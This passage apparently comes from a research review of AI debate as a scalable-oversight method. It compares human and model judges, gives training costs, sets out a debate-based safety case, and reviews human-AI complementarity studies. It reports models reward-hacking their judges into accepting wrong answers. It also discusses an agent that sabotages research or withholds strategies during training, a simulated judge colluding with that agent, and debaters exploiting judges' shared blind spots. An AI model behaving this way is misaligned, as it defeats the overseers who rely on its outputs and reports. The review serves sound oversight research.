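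Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, and updated all the model's parameters during training. Any of these differences could explain why debate reduced hacking in one study but not the other. Because two such similar experiments had different results, neither can support a confident prediction about human judges.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. If so, reward hacking of human judges would get worse as AI systems improve. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether reward hacking depends on this gap in ability or only on the judge's own skill.

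In an experiment without debate, Wang trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, and a frozen judge that wasn't given the correct answer marked each solution right or wrong. The judges accepted more solutions as training went on, but the solutions barely improved. In one of the 12 pairings of model and judge, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

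The wrong answers that judges accepted often contained ordinary mistakes. In one example, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer.

Wang measured how deeply a model had fooled its judge by the fraction

*h* = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and FPR₀ is that share before training. The strongest judge, with 7 billion parameters, went from accepting 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers to accepting 47%, which gives an *h* of about 0.37. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters went from 45% to 99%, or about 0.98.

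Judges that were better before training at telling right answers from wrong ones were less deeply fooled by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The results on speed were also evidence against the gap explanation. Wang had chosen in advance two pairs of cases to compare, and in both, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner. In one pair, *h* reached 0.5 after about 26 training steps for that judge, compared with about 90 for the other. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

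This offers some hope for human judges, because developers can select and train judges even if they can't stop AI systems from becoming more capable. But all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, and debate is meant for the reverse situation. Judges of almost the same size also differed widely. Among those with 7 to 8 billion parameters, *h* leveled off anywhere from 0.37 to 0.85, depending on who made the judge. Since one model's results as a judge are such a poor guide to another's, they are unlikely to predict a person's weaknesses precisely.

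### People and models on the same material

A few studies allow a direct comparison between model and human judges. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. Some models agreed with individual human raters as much as the raters agreed with one another, and larger models generally ranked the speeches more like the humans did.

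The strong models, however, gave lower scores than human judges did, especially to computer-generated speeches. One model with 72 billion parameters gave speeches written by GPT-2, an early language model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the average from human judges. Both the model and the human judges gave speeches by people about 4. The ratings measure how good a speech is, so they can't show whether models and people would agree on which side is true.

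The table sets this study beside four others that gave people and models the same questions, debates or speeches. The percentages are judge accuracy.

| Study | People | Models | What matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo: 76% and 54% | Ranking of methods |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 70.1% after debate | GPT-4o: 69.8%; with personas, 78.5% | Accuracy, without personas |
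| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | 41.3% before debate, 57.6% after | GPT-5.2: 84.8% and 90.4%; Claude Sonnet 4: 85.3% and 78.9% | Direction of change, for GPT-5.2 only |
| Liu and colleagues, detective stories | 51% | Six models: 53% | Accuracy |
| Sternlicht and colleagues, speech quality | Average of 15 ratings | Lower scores from strong models | Order of the speeches |

Language models matched the accuracy of human judges in two of the four studies that measured it, and in both the match seems to be partly a coincidence. Adding personas alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy by nearly nine points.

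There is more evidence that human and model judges rank the methods similarly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in experiments with both kinds of judge, accuracy was lower with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. One exception is Michael and colleagues' test with GPT-4 debaters, where people did about equally well with both. Khan and colleagues also found that letting judges question the debaters helped neither people nor models. The two kinds of judge agree less when debate is compared with no help at all. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate helped the people but not most of the models.

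The hardest standard to test is whether people and models make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues planned to compare their 369 human judges with the six models that judged the same 68 debates, but left the comparison out of the paper. In the verdicts they published, the models were right 216 times out of 408, or 53%, very close to the humans' 51%.

The totals are similar, but the models did better on the stories where people did worse. People who explained their verdicts were right 72% and 66% of the time on the quarterback and necklace stories, but 51% and 29% of the time on the ones about a stolen trophy and a briefcase. The models were right 51% and 34% of the time on the first two stories and 71% and 56% on the others.

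Speaking order might account for this. People chose the first speaker in 61% of their verdicts and the models did so in 40%, and the truthful side spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories. Four stories are too few to rule out that the models also reasoned differently about the clues. Either way, a debater trained on these models' verdicts would have learned the wrong lesson about when people can be misled.

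People and language models do seem to share some weaknesses. Liu and colleagues selected rewrites that swayed models, and these rewrites also swayed people. People chose the manipulated side 58.6% of the time and models about 75%, although the selection inflates the models' figure. A debater that learns to manipulate a model judge could therefore become more manipulative toward people, even if it hasn't learned which questions people get wrong.

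### Models often know the answer already

Before the debates in Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each right about 85% of the time, while people were right about half the time. Debate could therefore raise the models' accuracy by at most about 15 points, compared with about 50 for people. Experiments that use knowledgeable models as judges can thus lead researchers to underestimate how much debate would help people.

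Results from language models standing in for human judges overstate the accuracy people would reach. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. A judge who finds a flaw may have to solve the problem independently, because a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. The language model used as the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. Most people couldn't solve competition mathematics problems in ten minutes, or perhaps at all.

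### Models don't tire or skim

A model processes the whole transcript every time, even on the eighth reading. The judge in the training study at first wrote about 3,000 words of evaluation per solution, which would take a person about 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. By contrast, some of the online workers in the first reading-comprehension study said they had ignored the arguments. In this respect, results from stand-in judges overestimate how well people would judge.

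The advantage is smaller than it looks, because a model can process every word without checking carefully. As the solver learned to hack the judge, the judge's evaluations shrank to about 500 words and became more superficial, even though the judge hadn't changed. Details that an attentive person might ignore, such as which side comes first, can also mislead small models. Results from the weakest stand-ins may therefore underestimate how well a careful reader would judge, though they could still be accurate for someone who doesn't read carefully.

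### Copies of a model share their errors

When a single frozen model judges every debate, a trick that works once will usually keep working. A varied group of people is harder to exploit. If a trick fools only one person in five, a debater who relies on it wins about 20% of the time instead of nearly always. Training experiments with a single model as judge therefore probably overestimate how fast debaters would learn to exploit a human panel, except when a trick relies on a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

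Sampling one model eight times doesn't remove these shared errors, and using different models may help less than expected. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) tested models as judges of debating systems that retrieve evidence. It found that leading models often agree strongly, partly because models from the same family share training data. Accuracy estimates based on this agreement didn't reliably match the official scores.

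Panels of models are a poor guide to how panels of people will judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, human groups that voted after a debate became significantly more accurate, while panels of models did not. But if developers train one reward model on many people's verdicts, the debaters again face a single judge with fixed blind spots.

### Confidence means different things

A training run can give partial reward when the judge is partly convinced. If the judge is a model, researchers can measure how convinced it is without asking it. Wang compared the probabilities that the judge assigned to "Yes" and "No", then rescaled the result using sample answers from before training. Kenton and colleagues used the share of eight votes that favored an answer.

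A human judge usually gives one verdict and one confidence rating, and the meaning of that rating varies from person to person. Khan and colleagues' judges, who had practiced calibration, tended to be underconfident, while Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident. Experiments that reward debaters according to a model's confidence therefore overestimate how well people without calibration practice would judge.

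A judge model's scores can also mislead. Wang's strongest judge gave the answer with the wrong sum a calibrated score of 0.82. The scores were calibrated on answers that the model being judged wrote before training, and those answers become less representative of its output as it learns what the judge accepts.

### The debaters' own relatives as judges

Language models that stand in for human judges often come from the same family as the debaters. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest, and speculated that models favor text from related models. No experiment has separated two other possible effects of using related models. The judge might follow a debater's reasoning more easily than a person would, so the results would overstate how well people can judge. It might also miss errors that a person would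 catch, because it shares the debater's weaknesses, and the results would then understate how well people can judge.

In their 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues say that people overseeing a far more capable AI might fail in ways a related model wouldn't. They also suggest that each generation of models may end up judging the next. Experiments with model judges would then apply directly to the judge developers use, and people would have to decide whether to trust that judge.

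## How much human time training would need, and ways to use it better

Liu and colleagues paid their judges $4.50 for a session expected to last 15 minutes, or $18 an hour, and got one verdict from each session. At that rate, 20,000 verdicts would take 5,000 hours and cost $90,000. Judges who stayed for several debates would need less time for each, because the 15 minutes also covered instructions, a practice round and questionnaires.

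The total rises quickly when the questions are harder. The table below assumes that a specialist earns $150 an hour and takes three hours to judge a difficult debate.

| What each verdict needs | Hours for 20,000 verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One layperson, 15 minutes | 5,000 | $90,000 |
| Five laypeople, 15 minutes each | 25,000 | $450,000 |
| One specialist, 15 minutes | 5,000 | $750,000 |
| One specialist, three hours | 60,000 | $9 million |
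| Five specialists, three hours each | 300,000 | $45 million |

A large AI company could easily afford the first row. The last row would require about 150 specialists working full-time for a year, and in some fields that many would be hard to find at any pay. Paying for five judges also helps only with mistakes they don't share.

### Reading and checking

At 250 words a minute, a person can read a 600-word debate in under two and a half minutes. Checking its claims takes far longer. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to research online whether single sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The raters got through about 25 sentences an hour in the first round, or one every 2.4 minutes, and 13 an hour in the last round, or one every 4.6 minutes.

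Checking one sentence therefore took at least as long as reading a whole debate. If the 600 words make up 30 sentences, checking all of them at these speeds would take 71 to 138 minutes. A judge with ten minutes could check two to four sentences, so how much time debate saves depends on whether the debaters direct the judge to the right ones.

### Training a model to predict the verdicts

If a training run included a million debates and each took 15 minutes to judge, people would need 250,000 hours to judge them all, at a cost of $4.5 million. Under the 2018 proposal, people would judge only a sample, say 20,000 debates, and developers would train a judge model to predict their verdicts. Developers would hold back some of those verdicts to test the judge model, which would then supply the reward for the other 980,000 debates.

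A model trained on many people's verdicts can average out their random errors, so it might be more accurate than any one of them. But the test can't reveal mistakes the model has learned from people.

The sample also goes out of date as debaters learn new arguments, because the judge model wasn't trained on human verdicts about them. Developers could instead collect the 20,000 verdicts in ten batches, each from the newest debates. This would take the same amount of human time and give them a chance to notice when the model's verdicts begin to differ from those of the human judges.

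Developers have other reasons to use fewer human verdicts. Shah and colleagues say that Google DeepMind's approach to very capable systems won't rely purely on human overseers, because supervision gets harder as the gap between the systems' abilities and the overseers' widens, especially when the systems operate at machine scale and speed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that the economic shift toward AI feedback makes human feedback less dependable as a corrective. It adds that people prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less skeptical, so collecting more human preferences doesn't necessarily improve oversight.

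### A safety case with a simulated judge

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer would have to show before relying on a judge model of this kind. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data center for about 12 hours, on tasks that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data center.

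The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Further training while the agent is in use keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Human judgment matters most for the second claim. Any action the agent takes can be debated, and a model called S simulates the human judge. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, that would explore every argument and counterargument and have simulated judges assess each line of argument. M would take too much computation to run, so debate has to give nearly the same answers with less.

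M's answers can be trusted only if the simulated verdicts are accurate. In the sketch, this means that both the people S imitates and S's imitation of them must have a limited rate of systematic error. The two rates can add up. If people are predictably wrong about 2% of small questions and S imitates them wrongly on another 3%, S gives the wrong verdict on 5%. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training.

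They suggest testing the first requirement with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare human verdicts with known answers. But people who judge mathematics well may not judge research plans well. Without known answers, researchers can only look for biases they already know about.

The main worry about the second requirement is that S might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps by colluding with the agent. A developer could try to show that S can't deceive this way, but this might not work if S is capable enough to be a good judge.

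Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and needs ten bad ones to sabotage a paper. If the error limit ε is 0.1% and errors are independent, it takes one bad action per run on average, and the chance of ten is about one in ten million. If ε is 1%, the chance is 54%. A tenfold difference in the error rate can therefore decide whether the safety case works. The agent must also be unable to save up its errors for a single run. The authors acknowledge that it is hard to know how much systematic human error is low enough. In a comment on *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked Irving how anyone would decide what to set ε to.

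As a further safeguard, developers would hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passed every one. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five debates only 0.03% of the time. But if the paper exploits a mistake that S always makes, it will pass all five.

Buhl and colleagues say the argument "is not strong with current techniques." They don't know how to guarantee that the agent didn't avoid some winning strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. They offer no evidence yet that small errors in the inputs would leave M's conclusions unchanged. A debater might also define a word differently in different parts of an argument, and judges who see only one part wouldn't notice. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to obtain, but are tentatively optimistic that better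 tools, better-chosen judges and better debate rules would help.

Later papers raise broader objections. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval doesn't indicate correctness on vague research tasks that are hard to supervise. It adds that debate may not work for these tasks because debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, five experiments that share a faulty data set may each look convincing, but together they provide little more evidence than one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after it is built, whereas engineers in other safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

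### Choosing judges and giving them practice

Selecting good judges costs little compared with the rest of the budget. Suppose a developer tests 100 applicants on 20 debates each, using questions with known answers. At 15 minutes per debate and $18 an hour, this takes 500 hours and costs $9,000. If the developer hires everyone who gets at least 18 right, a person whose true accuracy is 90% has a 68% chance of passing, and one whose true accuracy is 70% has a 4% chance. The developer can't tell from this test whether those who pass share blind spots on questions whose answers nobody knows.

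Practice also seems to help. In Jain and colleagues' study, unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in the last, when the same pool had done more fact-checking. They had also slowed down, and the study doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of taking longer.

Even so, the slower ratings made better use of raters' time. In the first round, a majority vote of about five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time and took about 13 minutes of work in total. In the last round, a single rating was more accurate and took less than five minutes, based on the average speed of all raters in that round, some of whom had AI help.

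There is less evidence about feedback. Workers in the first reading-comprehension study received feedback after every question but improved only slightly. Judges in Liu and colleagues' study received it during their practice round but still did little better than guessing. Neither study had a comparison group without feedback.

Liu and colleagues also mention checklists, explicit decision criteria and training as proposed remedies for the biases of courtroom judges, but they didn't test them. A checklist for debate could include checking whether each side answered the other's main point and whether a key word kept the same meaning throughout. These checks address mistakes that judges have made in past experiments, but they would take the judge time.

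Software could also direct the judge's attention. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes training a model on data from psychology experiments to recognize claims that are likely to deceive people. The system would block those claims or send them for further review. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong. Both ideas require someone to predict human mistakes, and a poorly designed filter would also block true claims that sound suspicious.

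### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Human time is better used if people judge only the cases where an AI judge has low confidence. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences. Their AI rater searched the web and assessed each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid assessments that agreed with the most common verdict. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters.

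On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was 60.5%, while people reached 71.3%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. At the first round's speed, people would need about 61 hours to rate the 280 sentences and 419 hours to rate the full set. The team chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

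This method misses mistakes the AI is confident about. The published percentages imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong and that people would never see about 125 of them. Training a debater against such a system would reward false arguments that are convincing enough to avoid human review. Developers could counter this by also sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts.

Two later studies found less benefit. One of them, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), combined people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the best combination reached 69.3%, a difference the study was far too small to confirm. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no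 better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions. Small groups of people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, but the groups and Claude often erred on different questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. No method the team tried for choosing between them came close to that. Across 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and pairing, even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone.

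People can therefore correct many AI mistakes, but developers don't yet have a reliable way to find them. Jain and colleagues succeeded partly because their AI's confidence was a fairly accurate guide to whether it was right.

### Help that makes judges worse at catching mistakes

AI can also help the judge directly. Jain and colleagues showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Some saw only its search results and quotations from web pages. Others also saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence. One group saw two complete cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side.

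Only the search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The table shows why the other kinds of help did less and includes results from the two later studies. It gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people who had no help.

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8 | No significant change |
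| Quotations, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | About +15 | Significantly worse |
| One-turn debate (Jain and colleagues) | No significant change | No significant change |
| Two likeliest answers, with explanations (Xu and colleagues) | +17 | No significant change |
| Three likeliest answers, with explanations (Shi and colleagues) | +7 | −16 |
| Question split into parts, many already answered (Shi and colleagues) | +12 | −14 |

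Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on it too much, following the AI even when it was wrong. Showing both sides avoided this, but the debate gave no measurable benefit, and raters who saw it did significantly worse than those who saw only search results and quotations. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the debate. The debaters could not reply to each other, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates, but it is another case in which people benefited more from the evidence than from the arguments.

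Over-reliance is especially harmful in training, because human judges are there to catch the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues' raters were slightly more accurate overall when the AI split up the question (64.5% versus 62.5%), but they corrected fewer of its errors. On unsafe plans for an AI agent, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9% with the split question and to 81.2% with the list of three answers. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the differences.

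Like a debate, their list of three answers showed people a case for each answer. The software hid the AI's ranking and shuffled the order. Yet when the AI's favorite was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% on questions about values. The explanation for the AI's favorite may have been more convincing, and in a debate an opponent would at least have a reason to attack it.

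Splitting up a question can also hide its purpose. In Xu and colleagues' study, people had to decide whether an AI was being deceptive in conversations about everyday subjects such as gardening. The assistant helping them divided the conversations into questions about gardening and never asked about deception. This kind of help didn't improve accuracy on any of the three sets of deception questions.

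Help that works at first may later stop being useful. Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3%, by sending the uncertain sentences to people who saw the search results and quotations. But some of these people had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement over 89.3%. In the last round, the same help made no significant difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. A developer would have to keep testing the help as the judges improved.

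### What British researchers want measured

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants psychologists and other researchers to study these problems. In 2025, the fund behind its alignment program gave grants of £50,000 to £1 million. At crowd-work rates, a grant in the middle of that range would easily pay for 20,000 verdicts.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) explains the institute's interest. Training depends on human judgment at every stage, but researchers have seldom examined how people make these judgments. The paper names five bottlenecks: biased judgment that varies with context, conflicting values, limited attention and throughput, limited ability to imagine what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to verify answers. Paying for more hours mainly helps with throughput.

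AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda proposes testing these concerns by measuring whether training improves when developers give confident verdicts more weight, pool several people's answers, or have judges discuss a case first. Small experiments have begun to test pooling and discussion after debates, but they measured the accuracy of verdicts, not the behavior of a model trained on them.

Another question in the agenda is whether extra time to reflect is worth getting fewer verdicts. With 5,000 hours, a developer can collect 20,000 verdicts at 15 minutes each or 10,000 at 30 minutes. If errors are random, a verdict's value for training is roughly proportional to (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the judge's accuracy. Raising accuracy from 60% to 65% more than doubles this value, so the slower verdicts would be better. Raising it from 80% to 85% increases the value by only about a third, so the developer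 would do better with more verdicts. AISI also wants to know whether people can tell which cases deserve more time, since they could then do better than any fixed limit.

AISI also asks which questions help a judge find out whether a strong model is right, and whether people ignore weaker AI assistants or follow them too closely. It also asks how to keep human auditors alert when almost everything they see is harmless. Sending auditors uncertain cases might help. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong on 12% of all sentences but 40% of the uncertain ones, so people who saw only the uncertain sentences would find mistakes much more often.

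For debate itself, the agenda calls for testing methods that so far rest mostly on theory, such as prover-estimator debate and cross-examination, with human participants. Cross-examination is hard to reproduce with human debaters because nobody can question several identical copies of a person. AISI also wants researchers to make small changes to what people see in these protocols and measure how often the final answer changes. This would begin to test the stability assumption, for which Buhl and colleagues had no evidence.
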